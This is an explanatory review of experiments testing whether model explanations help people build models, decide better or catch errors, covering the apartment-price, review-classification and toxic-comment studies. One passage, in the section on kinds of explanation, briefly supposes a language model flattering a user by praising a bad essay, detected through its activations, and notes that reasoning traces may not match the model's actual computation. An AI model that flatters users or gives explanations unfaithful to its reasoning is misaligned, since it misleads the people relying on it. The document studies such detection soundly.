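# Do interpretability methods help people build better models, make better decisions or catch model errors?

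## What is claimed for explanations, and how people are used to test it

A machine-learning model turns an input, such as a patient's record or a photograph, into an output, such as a diagnosis or a label. It learns from examples, and what it learns is usually stored in thousands or billions of numbers that no one can read as reasons. Interpretability researchers try to make such models understandable. Some methods keep the model simple enough to read directly, while others leave a complex model unchanged and add a procedure that accounts for its behaviour afterwards. Most methods produce explanations, where an explanation is any information a person sees alongside an output about why the model gave that output.

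### Three promises

People mostly want explanations for practical reasons. They hope explanations will help developers build better models, make users better at tasks such as diagnosing a patient or pricing a flat, and help both groups notice when an output is wrong.

All three hopes appear in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced the popular explanation method LIME. Its example for developers is a program that sorts messages from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The program scored 94% on messages not used in training, high enough that most people would be tempted to trust it. LIME's explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. Such a word is a spurious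 cue, a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but has no real bearing on it. A developer who spots one can clean the data and retrain the program.

Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate how explanations could help users with the example of a doctor whose model predicts flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor can then use medical knowledge to judge whether that is a sound basis for acting. Explanations are expected to help people catch errors in the same way. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) write in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that an explanation that makes no sense should make the person responsible for the decision sceptical of the output. According to Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, explanations are supposed to show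 developers when a model relies on spurious cues and domain experts when to follow its prediction.

Evidence for one of these promises is weak evidence for the others. A developer may have days to judge a whole model, while a loan officer has minutes to judge one application. If an explanation makes a user more likely to accept whatever the model outputs, and the model is usually right, her decisions can improve on average while she catches fewer of its mistakes.

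### Kinds of explanation

The simplest way to explain a model is to show people how it computes its predictions. A linear regression multiplies each feature of the input by a fixed number, its coefficient, and adds up the results. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) showed people a model of New York apartment prices with its coefficients, including $350,000 for each bathroom. This kind of explanation is exact because the model uses these same coefficients to compute its predictions.

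Complex models offer no such sum to read, so researchers compute one. A feature attribution scores how much each part of the input (a word, a pixel, a column in a table) contributed to the output; the doctor's list of symptoms is an example. LIME gets its scores by trial. To explain the label on a review, it removes words at random to make many altered copies, runs the model on each copy, gives more weight to the copies that stay close to the original, and fits a small linear model to the results. Formally, it picks the simple model $g$ that achieves

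$$\min_{g} \; \big[\, \text{mismatch}_x(f, g) + \text{complexity}(g) \,\big]$$

where $f$ is the model that needs explaining and $x$ the input. The first term measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ on inputs close to $x$, and the second penalises complexity, for instance by capping the number of words. The coefficients of the winning $g$ are the explanation. SHAP, the other common method, scores a feature by how much its inclusion changes the output, averaged over all the orders in which the features could come in. Either way the person sees an account of the model, and the account can be off. As Ribeiro and colleagues concede, a model that behaves in a strongly non-linear way even close to $x$ may have no faithful linear summary.

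For images, a feature attribution is shown as a saliency map, a heat map over the picture. If a classifier labels a photograph "wolf" and the map highlights the snow behind the animal, the viewer has reason to suspect that the classifier is relying on a spurious cue.

Other explanations use examples or text instead of arithmetic. The survey *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021) gives the example of a system that supports a predicted house price by showing similar homes and their actual prices. Such examples are usually the training cases nearest to the input in the model's internal representation. A model or a human expert can also write a rationale in ordinary language. For law-school admission questions, Bansal and colleagues condensed a preparation book's explanation of the correct answer to at most two sentences and wrote their own, similarly short arguments for the wrong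 answers. Such text is relevant to whether an answer is right but gives no information about how the model reached it.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can write their own explanations. A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer, which the user sees in full or in summary. For example, a model asked whether a 14:50 train that takes 95 minutes arrives before 16:30 may write that 95 minutes after 14:50 is 16:25, and then answer yes. A reader can check each step, but the written steps do not necessarily match the computation that produced the answer.

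Specialists can also examine a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Researchers have methods for finding patterns of activations that go with a concept, such as flattery. If the flattery pattern gets stronger while the model praises a bad essay, an investigator has evidence of flattery that the wording of the praise may not provide. Tools that examine a model's internals are called white-box tools, while black-box tools use only its inputs and outputs.

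### The demand for tests with people

An explanation can look sensible to the researcher who designed it and still be of no use to anyone. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that the evaluation of interpretability largely came down to "you'll know it when you see it". For example, a researcher might declare a class of models such as rule lists interpretable, then present an algorithm that optimised within that class. Doshi-Velez and Kim asked that the evaluation match the claim, and sorted evaluations into three levels.

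Application-grounded tests, the most demanding level, have real users do the real task or a shortened version of it. For example, doctors diagnose patients with the help of the explanation, and the researcher checks whether they find more errors or discriminate less. Human-grounded tests give lay people simplified tasks. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) told participants that a system had studied the food preferences of aliens, gave them rules linking weather and mood to kinds of food, and asked them to work out what the system would recommend. They used aliens so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Functionally-grounded tests involve no people and use a formal property, such as how few features a model uses, as a proxy for the quality of the explanation.

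Tests closer to real use cost more. Doctors' time is expensive, crowd workers are cheap, and counting features costs almost nothing. But the cheap tests depend on the expensive ones to show that they measure something useful. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought tests of formal properties were most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the class of models, though they made exceptions for immature methods and for cases where a human experiment would be unethical. Guessing a model's output is also a proxy task, meaning that it stands in for the real use of an explanation, so success at it matters only as far as it carries over to that use. Six years after Doshi-Velez and Kim, Chen and Talwalkar still objected that researchers typically optimise explanation methods for narrow technical goals unconnected to the uses they advertise.

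### The standard experiment

To test whether explanations help people decide, a researcher picks a task with known right answers and fixes a set of cases. For one of their tasks Bansal and colleagues chose 50 beer reviews, which participants had to label as positive or negative, and a model that got 84% of them right. Participants read the instructions and pass a short screening or practice round. A random draw then assigns each of them to a condition:

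- human alone, with the case and nothing from the model;
- prediction only, with the case and the model's output;
- prediction with confidence, which adds the model's estimate of how likely its output is to be right;
- prediction with explanation, often with the confidence as well.

All participants work through the same cases, and every group that sees the model's outputs sees the same ones. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues call this a key feature of their design because it lets them attribute any difference in behaviour between the groups with a model to how they presented it. The researcher then scores the participants' final decisions against the correct answers, and scores the model alone on the same cases for comparison.

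Smaller choices about procedure and pay affect what the results mean. Participants may see the model's output at once, or they may have to give their own answer first and then get a chance to revise it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used the two-step procedure. Bansal and colleagues offered a bonus for accuracy above 90% on the reviews, which nobody could earn by copying a model that was right 84% of the time.

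The effect of an explanation should be measured against the prediction-only condition, in which people see the model's prediction, with or without its confidence, but no explanation. People who get help from a good model tend to beat unaided people whether or not they see an explanation, because they can copy its answers. Bansal and colleagues tabulate an earlier study on fake hotel reviews in which people scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with a model's labels and explanations. Those two scores don't show how much of the 23.5-point gain came from the explanations and how much from the labels. The model alone scored 87.0%, so a participant who ignored every explanation and copied every label would have done better still.

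Bansal and colleagues used a stronger baseline, which was the model's prediction shown with its confidence. Most models can produce a confidence score, and in practice the score is correlated with how likely the model is to err, so an explanation should add something beyond it. However, this baseline depends on the quality of the scores, and those from neural networks are often badly calibrated. Bansal and colleagues had to correct theirs before showing them to anyone.

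The design can also be adapted for developers. Their task is to choose between two models or repair one, and the comparison group gets the data, outputs and accuracy figures a developer would have anyway.

### What the experiments measure

Simulatability is how well a person can predict the model's output on a given input, whether or not that output is right. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured it as $|m - u_m|$, the gap between the model's predicted price $m$ for an apartment and the participant's guess $u_m$ of that prediction. A participant with a small gap has understood the model but may still be unable to tell when it is wrong. For example, someone who has learned that the model adds $350,000 for each bathroom can predict that it will give a high price to an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, but may not notice that the price is far too high.

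The measures of reliance come from crossing the correctness of the output with what the person does about it.

| | Person accepts the output | Person rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Model's output is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **Model's output is wrong** | Overreliance | Caught error |

Overreliance means accepting the model's output when it is wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts a mistaken AI diagnosis without checking it against the patient's symptoms. Underreliance means rejecting an output that is right. The error-catching rate is the share of the model's wrong outputs that the person rejects or corrects, so it is calculated from the bottom row only.

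Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases right. When people see only the prediction, they accept 80 of the 90 right outputs and reject 6 of the 10 wrong ones, which makes 86 correct decisions. An explanation then makes them more inclined to agree, so they accept 86 of the right outputs and reject only 3 of the wrong ones. Their accuracy rises from 86% to 89%, but the share of errors they catch falls from 60% to 30%. This would look like a success if measured only by the accuracy of the final decision, which 16 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis used. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) avoids the problem by reporting adherence to correct advice separately from "corrective override" of incorrect advice.

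The 89% in the example also falls short of the 90% that the model would have scored with nobody watching. Complementary performance means that a person and a model together do better than either does alone:

$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{team}} > \max(\text{accuracy}_{\text{human}}, \text{accuracy}_{\text{model}})$$

Bansal and colleagues argue that a rational developer would deploy a human-AI team only if it improved the decision. That standard is fair where full automation is an option. Where law or ethics rules it out, a team that scores below the model may still be the best arrangement available, and the case for an explanation then depends on whether people decide better with it than with the model's prediction alone.

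The table doesn't show whether the model influenced a person's answer, because someone who accepts a correct output may already have held that view. Experiments with the two-step procedure can address this. The researcher looks only at cases where either the person's first answer or the model's output was correct, but not both, and checks whether people switched when the model was right and kept their own answer when it was wrong.

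When a model predicts a price or another number, there is no clear line between accepting and rejecting its prediction. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore measured deviation, $|m - u_a|$, the distance between the model's price $m$ and the participant's final estimate $u_a$. For ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than the participants, a small deviation was desirable. For apartments with odd layouts, which the model priced far too high, a large deviation meant that the participant had corrected the mistake.

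## Does seeing a model's workings help people correct its apartment prices?

Linear regression ought to be the easiest case for interpretability, because its coefficients describe exactly how it works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used it to test whether seeing a model's workings helps people use the model well. They ran four experiments with 3,800 participants in total, first posting the results in 2018 and publishing them in 2021. They pre-registered their hypotheses before running each experiment, which makes it harder to present a lucky finding as a planned one.

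### One set of predictions, four presentations

In the first experiment, participants estimated what apartments on the Upper West Side of Manhattan had sold for. They saw eight features of each apartment: bedrooms, bathrooms, square footage, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. Four groups of about 250 people each also saw a model's prediction, and a fifth group worked without a model. In a 2 by 2 design, the model used either two of the features (bathrooms and square footage) or all eight, and the screen either showed its coefficients or hid them. When the coefficients were hidden, participants could still see which features the model used, but not how it weighted them.

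Two models with different features would normally give different predictions, which would have spoiled the comparison. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues therefore fitted the two-feature model first, reused its coefficients in the larger model, and fitted only the six remaining ones. Both models explained 82% of the variation in prices. For the ordinary apartments, the researchers then picked ones where the two predictions matched when rounded to the nearest $100,000. All four groups therefore saw the same apartments with the same predicted prices.

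Participants practised on ten apartments and learned the real price after each one. They then worked through twelve test apartments without feedback. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the sale price. The first ten test apartments had ordinary layouts. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced both far too high. These two came last because people tend to trust a model less after seeing it make a mistake.

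### A bathroom worth $350,000

The two-feature model computes its price as

$$m = 350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + 1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - 260{,}000$$

The last apartment had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000, which participants saw rounded to $1.5 million. With one bathroom, the same apartment would be priced at $816,000, so the two extra bathrooms add $700,000. During practice, participants had seen a good comparison, a one-bedroom, one-bathroom apartment of 750 square feet that sold for $849,000.

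Anyone who read the coefficients could have noticed that the model adds the same amount for every bathroom, regardless of how many bedrooms the apartment has or how much living space is left. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noticed this and invented the apartment to exploit it. They expected participants who saw the coefficients to be better at catching the mistake. But they thought people who understood a model might also follow it more, so they registered only the hypothesis that the groups would differ.

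Participants who saw the coefficients corrected the price less than participants who did not, which the researchers had not expected (F(1,994)=8.81, p=0.003, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the presentation had no effect). Participants who saw the two-feature model's coefficients estimated $1.48 million on average, almost the same as the model's price.

The harm was small, though. The sums of squares in the paper's appendix imply that people who saw the coefficients stayed roughly $37,000 closer to the model's price on average, compared with the $700,000 that the extra bathrooms added. Participants in all four groups with a model, whether or not they saw its coefficients, gave higher prices for both odd apartments than participants who had no model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect anchoring, in which seeing a number pulls a person's own estimate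 towards it.

The other odd apartment was a real one with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. It sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1,190,000. The four groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved from the model's price (p=0.379), but people who saw the model's coefficients estimated the true price less accurately than people who did not (F(1,994)=31.98, p<0.001).

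### Understanding the model did not mean using it better

Participants who saw the two-feature model's coefficients guessed their model's predictions more accurately than everyone else (t(994)=−12.06, p<0.001). The group that saw eight coefficients was the least accurate, worse even than the groups that saw none, and its average error was $129,000 larger than the best group's.

Being able to predict the model did not make people follow it more closely, even on ordinary apartments, where following it would have helped. People with the visible two-feature model stayed no closer to its predictions than people with the hidden eight-feature model (t(994)=0.67, p=0.5). The two models differ in both the number of features and their visibility, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of either. In an unplanned comparison, the group with eight visible coefficients strayed furthest from the model's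 predictions (p=0.018). People with the visible two-feature model did report slightly more confidence in its predictions, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

Visible coefficients also did not help people catch errors, as the three-bathroom apartment had shown. On ordinary apartments, the presentation hardly affected the accuracy of people's final estimates. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report that the largest gap between any two of the four groups was about $16,000, when the average apartment cost $1.2 million. All four groups were more accurate than people who had no model and less accurate than the model alone. On the real two-bathroom apartment, however, people without a model came closest to the true price, and the model was furthest off.

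### Three further experiments

One possible explanation for the unexpected result in Experiment 1 was that participants from all over the United States were unfamiliar with Manhattan prices. In Experiment 2, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues divided the prices and fees by ten, to bring them near the national median, and recruited 750 new people. They also registered a more specific hypothesis, that visible coefficients would make people worse at correcting the model. The results for the three-bathroom apartment supported it (p<0.001). The average gap was about $7,000 on a predicted price of about $150,000, which is proportionally larger than in Experiment 1. The results for simulation and for following the model were the same as before. Because the researchers predicted the harm this time, Experiment 2 is better evidence for it than Experiment 1.

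Experiment 3 used the two-step procedure, in which people answer before and after they see the model, to measure how far the model moved them. The measure, weight of advice, comes from research on how people take advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is the person's estimate before seeing the model's prediction $m$, and $u_2$ is their estimate afterwards. Suppose someone starts at $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and settles on $1.2 million. She has moved $300,000 of a possible $600,000, so her weight of advice is 0.5. The measure is 0 for someone who ignores the model and 1 for someone who adopts its price. It is undefined when the first estimate equals the prediction, and the researchers left those cases out.

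The measure only works if seeing the model cannot influence participants' first estimates. In a pilot, participants estimated an apartment's price, saw the model's prediction, revised their estimate, and moved on to the next apartment. Those who could see the two-feature model's workings soon began giving first estimates close to predictions they had not yet seen, presumably because they had learned that the model added $350,000 per bathroom and were doing the same. In the full experiment, 1,000 new participants therefore priced all twelve apartments before they heard anything about a model. They then saw the model's prediction for each apartment and revised their estimates.

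Weight of advice was not significantly higher for the visible two-feature model than for the hidden eight-feature one (p=0.205). Labeling the hidden eight-feature model "Human Expert" for an extra group made no significant difference either. Unlike before, people who saw coefficients corrected the model's prices for the odd apartments about as much as people who did not.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had two explanations for why the harm disappeared. One was information overload, by which they meant an overload of visual attention rather than working memory. On this account, people busy looking at coefficients may not notice that a one-bedroom apartment has three bathrooms. In Experiment 3, participants had already looked at each apartment without a model on the screen, which gave them a chance to notice anything strange.

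The other explanation was anchoring. In the first two experiments, participants gave their final estimate of the price with their own guess of the model's prediction still on the screen. People who knew the two coefficients guessed the prediction accurately, so they saw a figure near $1.5 million for the three-bathroom apartment. People who couldn't see the coefficients guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the odd layout. In Experiment 3, the screen instead showed each person's own first estimate of the price, and either change could have removed the harm.

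Experiment 4 was designed to distinguish between the explanations. The 800 new participants no longer guessed the model's prediction, which removed that anchor. All of them used the two-feature model, with its coefficients either visible or hidden. Half of them saw a red note on the odd apartments about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, with a request to take it into account. Participants again saw the three-bathroom apartment, along with an even stranger made-up one that had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 350 square feet and that the model priced at $1,140,000.

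Without the note, seeing the coefficients again made people worse at correcting the model's prices for both apartments (p<0.001 for each), so anchoring on a guess of the model's prediction cannot be the whole cause. With the note, people corrected more overall, and the difference between visible and hidden coefficients disappeared for the larger apartment and was no longer significant for the smaller one (p=0.101). The 726-square-foot apartment appeared in all four experiments, so its results can be compared across them.

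| Experiment | Participants | What people did before their final estimate | Effect of visible coefficients on correcting the three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manhattan prices | 1,250 | Guessed the model's prediction | Corrected less (p=0.003) |
| 2. Prices divided by ten | 750 | Guessed the model's prediction | Corrected less (p<0.001) |
| 3. Own estimate first | 1,000 | Priced every apartment without a model | No significant difference (p=0.847) |
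| 4. Without the note | 397 | Saw the model's prediction | Corrected less (p<0.001) |
| 4. With the note | 403 | Saw the model's prediction and a warning | No significant difference (p=0.996) |

### Is information overload the cause?

The results of Experiments 3 and 4 are what one would expect if people overlook the layout when they can see the model's coefficients. Showing them the apartment earlier removes the harm, and so does pointing out the layout.

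But the cause could also be persuasion. A participant may notice the three bathrooms, read that each is worth $350,000, and conclude that the price must be right. A note asking her to consider the layout would counter that too. Eye-tracking or interviews might have shown which explanation was right, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues collected no such data, and they acknowledge that this limits what they can say about people's reasoning.

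If overload is the problem, people should do worse when they see eight coefficients than when they see two. On ordinary apartments, the group that saw eight was worst at guessing the model's predictions, strayed furthest from them and made the least accurate estimates. But on the three-bathroom apartment, the group that saw two coefficients gave the average estimate closest to the model's inflated price, in both Experiment 1 and Experiment 2. Anchoring could explain this, because that group was the best at guessing the model's price. Experiment 4 removed the guessing but used only the two-feature model, so it couldn't show whether people are more likely to miss an odd apartment when they see eight coefficients than when they see two.

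More recent work somewhat supports the persuasion account. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether cars were worth more or less than $15,000. About half saw SHAP scores with the AI's answer, and the rest saw no explanation. The model was right 98% of the time, so the researchers tampered with some of its inputs to produce clear mistakes. They counted how often people dropped a correct first answer for a wrong one from the AI.

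The explanations made the AI seem more transparent. Perceived transparency was directly associated with fewer switches to a wrong answer. But it was also associated with more trust in the AI's competence and a greater tendency to hold the AI responsible for the outcome, and these attitudes were associated with more such switches. Matschak and colleagues deliberately kept the explanations short to avoid overloading people, so information overload is unlikely to explain these extra switches. However, they measured the attitudes with a questionnaire after the task and did not vary them experimentally, so the study can't show whether trust led people to switch or switching led them to report trust.

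A third possibility is that some people don't understand coefficients. In *Comparables XAI* (2026), participants thought aloud as they estimated values such as house prices with an AI's help. Those who liked the linear factors tended to have technical backgrounds, while less technical participants struggled to understand them. Similar cases, shown with both the AI's prediction and the actual value, were easier to use. One participant noticed that the AI's predictions were too low for all of them, and so raised their own estimate. Similar cases help people catch errors more directly than coefficients do, because they show whether the model's predictions have been too high or too low.

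### How far the result reaches

The evidence for harm comes from three odd apartments, two of them invented. An invented apartment has no sale price, so the researchers could measure how far people moved from the model's price but not how close they came to the right one. A 726-square-foot apartment with three bathrooms seems unlikely to sell for $1.5 million, but we don't know how much people should have corrected that price. All three apartments also test the same fault, which is that the model overvalues bathrooms. Visible coefficients might work better for a fault that is obvious from the coefficients themselves, such as a model that subtracts money for extra floor space.

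The participants were lay people recruited online, who were paid between $1.00 and $2.50 regardless of how well they did. Flat pay gave them little reason to work through the arithmetic that would have exposed the mistake, though it can't by itself explain a difference between groups paid the same way. An estate agent with a commission at stake might well do the arithmetic. Researchers can at least reward accuracy. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), which studied whether a visible model makes people more willing to rely on it, offered up to £5 for predicting bicycle rentals, with less money for larger errors.

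The finding that people should have copied the model on ordinary apartments may generalize less well. Participants with the two-feature model could see six features that it ignored, which may have made them doubt it. The doubt was misplaced, because those six features added almost nothing to the model's accuracy. But people may have good reason to depart from a model that ignores more useful features. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) used a house-price model that lacked three features participants could see, and adding them would have raised its accuracy from 69.77% to 80.63%.

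Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues have published their data and code, but no independent team appears to have published a direct replication. They found the harm again themselves, in Experiment 2 and in the half of Experiment 4 without the warning. Their remedy is also untested outside the laboratory, where they knew in advance which apartments were odd and wrote the warning to fit. They suggest that a deployed system could use a second model to flag unusual cases, but that model would miss some and raise false alarms on others, and people who have seen enough false alarms may stop reading the warnings.

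## Do explanations help a person and a model do better together than apart?

In the apartment experiments, people priced ordinary apartments more accurately with a model than without one, but the model alone did better still. Bansal and colleagues reviewed studies in which explanations seemed to improve people's decisions, and in every study they tabulated, the model alone did better than the person and model together. They then ran a large experiment to test whether explanations help when the person has as much to contribute as the model.

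### Earlier studies that seemed to show a benefit

One of the earlier studies, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The table gives their scores along with others that Bansal and colleagues collected. Where a study had several experiments, they chose one in which the person and the model were most evenly matched.

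| Task | Measure | Person alone | Model alone | Person with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews, Lai and Tan | Accuracy | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Fake hotel reviews, follow-up study | Accuracy | 54.6% | 86.3% | 74.0% |
| Income bracket | Accuracy | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Nutrition of a meal | Accuracy | 46% | 75% | 74% |
| Low blood oxygen during surgery | AUC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
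| Loan defaults | Score scaled from person alone (0) to model alone (1) | 0 | 1 | 0.682 |
| Apartment prices | Average error | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

Bansal and colleagues found one possible exception, a 2005 study of book recommendations. People and the system together probably did better than either alone, but the study did not compare the explanations with anything simpler, such as the book's title or the system's rating.

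The last column also doesn't show what the explanations added to the predictions. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021), Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues checked whether five of these studies had found a benefit from adding explanations to the prediction. The nutrition study and Lai and Tan's study had found a benefit, the loan study had not, and the apartment and income studies had found some evidence of harm.

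Lai and Tan's participants each judged 20 reviews of Chicago hotels. They scored 51.1% alone, 61.9% with the model's label, and 72.5% with the label and a heatmap that shaded the ten words with the largest weights in the model. The 74.6% in the table comes from a group that saw no explanation, only the label and a sentence stating that the model was about 87% accurate. That sentence helped about as much as the heatmap.

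The heatmap's gain of 10.6 points over the label alone is large, but it came mostly from people agreeing with the model more often. Participants who saw the heatmap agreed with 78.7% of the labels. Someone who agreed with 78.7% of the labels at random, with no idea which were right, would have scored

$$0.787 \times 0.87 + 0.213 \times 0.13 \approx 71.2\%$$

which is only 1.3 points below what the participants achieved. When people are close to guessing and the model is right 87% of the time, anything that makes them agree with it will raise their accuracy. Lai and Tan showed this by shading random words for another group, which also increased agreement, to 73.4%. The real heatmap increased it significantly more (p<0.001), so people did respond to which words the model weighted. But the people who saw the real heatmap did not follow correct labels significantly more often than incorrect ones.

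### A model about as good as the people using it

A person has few chances to correct a model that is much more accurate than they are. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which people and the model were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people through an online marketplace for small paid tasks and assigned about 100 to each condition. Participants classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 law-school admission questions with four options each. In pilot studies, unaided people scored 87% on the beer reviews, 85% on the book reviews and 67% on the law questions. The model scored 84% on both sets of reviews and 65% on the law questions.

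One group on each task worked without a model. The others saw its answer in one of these forms:

- **Confidence only.** Participants saw the answer and the model's confidence in it, which every other group with a model saw as well.
- **Top answer explained.** For reviews, the screen highlighted the words that LIME scored as most important for the model's label. For law questions, it showed a short written argument for the model's answer.
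- **Top two answers explained.** The screen also highlighted the evidence for the opposite label in a second colour, or gave an argument for the model's second choice.
- **Adaptive.** The screen explained only the top answer when the model was confident and the top two when it was not. For reviews, the dividing line was the model's median confidence, about 89%.
- **Adaptive, written by an expert.** For reviews, one of the researchers replaced LIME's highlights with a short, convincing phrase for each label. The law questions had only human-written explanations, because the researchers found no automatic method that could produce reasonable ones.

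Bansal and colleagues hoped that adaptive explanations would reduce people's trust only where the model was likely to be wrong. In one example, the model wrongly labelled a book review as positive, with 62.7% confidence. An explanation of only the top answer would have highlighted the most positive passage. The adaptive explanation also highlighted the most negative passage, which gave the participant a reason to doubt the label.

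### No gain over showing confidence

People and models did better together than either did alone on all three tasks, with or without explanations. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, the model scored 84% alone, and people scored 89% when they saw the model's label and confidence. Seeing the label and confidence also raised people's scores by 2.2% on the book reviews and 20.1% on the law questions, relative to what they scored alone.

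Explanations did not improve on showing confidence alone. On the beer reviews, participants who saw the top answer explained scored 88%, against 89% for those who saw only the model's confidence. The reported averages and spreads imply a 95% confidence interval of about −2.5 to +0.6 points for the effect of explanations, so a substantial benefit on this task is unlikely.

| Task | Top answer explained compared with confidence only | Effect on accuracy when the model was wrong |
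|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | No significant difference (p=0.24) | Worse |
| Book reviews | No significant difference (p=0.22) | 5% better |
| Law questions | No significant difference (p=0.64) | Worse |

Explaining the model's top answer tended to make people more accurate when the model was right. When it was wrong, the explanation made them less accurate on the beer reviews and law questions but not on the book reviews, perhaps because most people could easily see the model's mistakes there and learned to rely on it less. Of the book-review participants whose post-task survey answers the researchers coded, 30% had mostly ignored the model, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for law questions.

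Neither explaining two answers instead of one nor using adaptive explanations made a significant difference to overall accuracy on any task. Adaptive explanations made people less likely to agree with the model when its confidence was low, but most of its low-confidence answers were still right. The model had correctly labelled 18 of the 25 reviews in the less confident half of each set, so a participant who rejected all 25 labels would have introduced more errors than she corrected.

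Replacing LIME's highlights with the researcher's phrases didn't significantly improve accuracy either (p=0.19 for beer, p=0.43 for books). But on the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw the researcher's phrases called the model's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues might have concluded that the explanations worked if they had relied on these ratings.

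### How an unchanged average can hide two effects

Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 cases, and that explanations make people slightly more likely to be correct when it is right but much less likely to be correct when it is wrong:

| | Correct decisions when the model is right (80 cases) | Correct decisions when the model is wrong (20 cases) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 90%, or 72 | 40%, or 8 | 80 |
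| With explanations | 93%, or 74.4 | 28%, or 5.6 | 80 |

Accuracy is 80% in both rows, but with explanations people catch 5.6 errors on average instead of 8, a fall of 30%. In general, if the model is right on a share $p$ of the cases, the change in overall accuracy is

$$\Delta_{\text{overall}} = p\,\Delta_{\text{right}} + (1-p)\,\Delta_{\text{wrong}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{right}}$ is the change in people's accuracy on cases the model gets right, and $\Delta_{\text{wrong}}$ the change on cases it gets wrong. Here the two terms are 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 points and 0.2 × (−12) = −2.4 points, which cancel.

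The better the model, the more easily a small gain in people's accuracy on the cases it gets right can offset a large loss on the cases it gets wrong. If the model is right 80% of the time, a one-point gain on the first group offsets a four-point loss on the second. If it is right 95% of the time, the same gain offsets a nineteen-point loss. Overall accuracy is therefore least informative about error-catching when the model is very good, which is also when people are most tempted to stop checking. Even if overall accuracy is unchanged, the outcome may be worse in practice, for instance if each missed error is a missed tumour and each needless correction leads only to a second look.

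The results for beer reviews and law questions fit this pattern, but the evidence that explanations made people catch fewer errors is weaker than the evidence that they left average accuracy unchanged. Each set of reviews contained only eight wrong predictions, and the law questions contained seven. Everyone saw the same wrong predictions, so a few unusual cases could have influenced the result, however many people took part.

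### Toxic comments

Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don’t Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, went further and chose cases on which the model was often wrong, so that an explanation couldn't raise accuracy just by persuading people to agree with the model. An explanation of an unreliable model can help only if people overturn the model's mistakes more often than they disregard its correct answers.

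First, 108 people rated 96 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Another 480 people, each given half the comments, then predicted what share of the raters had found each one toxic: under a quarter, a quarter to a half, a half to three quarters, or over three quarters. The model picked the right band for only 37.5% of the comments. Its explanations highlighted the words and phrases it treated as toxic. The instructions warned participants that the model was "not entirely reliable". Participants earned five cents for each correct prediction.

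| What participants saw with the comment | Accuracy | Agreement with the model | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.4% | 43.2% | 10.2 |
| Highlights only | 51.4% | 43.6% | 9.8 |
| Prediction only | 52.5% | 53.5% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 53.3% | 10.0 |

Showing people the model's prediction made them agree with the model more (p<0.001), even though it was less accurate than they were. Adding highlights changed neither accuracy nor agreement, but it saved people about two seconds per comment (p=0.032). Carton and colleagues also tried highlighting only the most toxic passage, or only words from a simple list of toxic terms, and neither version worked better or worse than the full highlights. They had recruited enough people for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in accuracy.

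Here, too, the averages hid opposite effects. The model highlighted little or nothing in comments it classified as harmless, and the lack of highlights made people more likely to agree with those predictions. When it predicted that a comment was toxic, the highlights made people somewhat less likely to agree. Among people who saw no predictions, highlights increased the share of toxic comments they missed from 27.6% to 35.3% (p=0.004) and reduced the share of harmless comments they called toxic from 17.9% to 13.3% (p=0.034). Carton and colleagues suspect that people concentrated on the highlighted words and overlooked toxic content elsewhere. A moderator using such a tool might work faster but miss more abuse.

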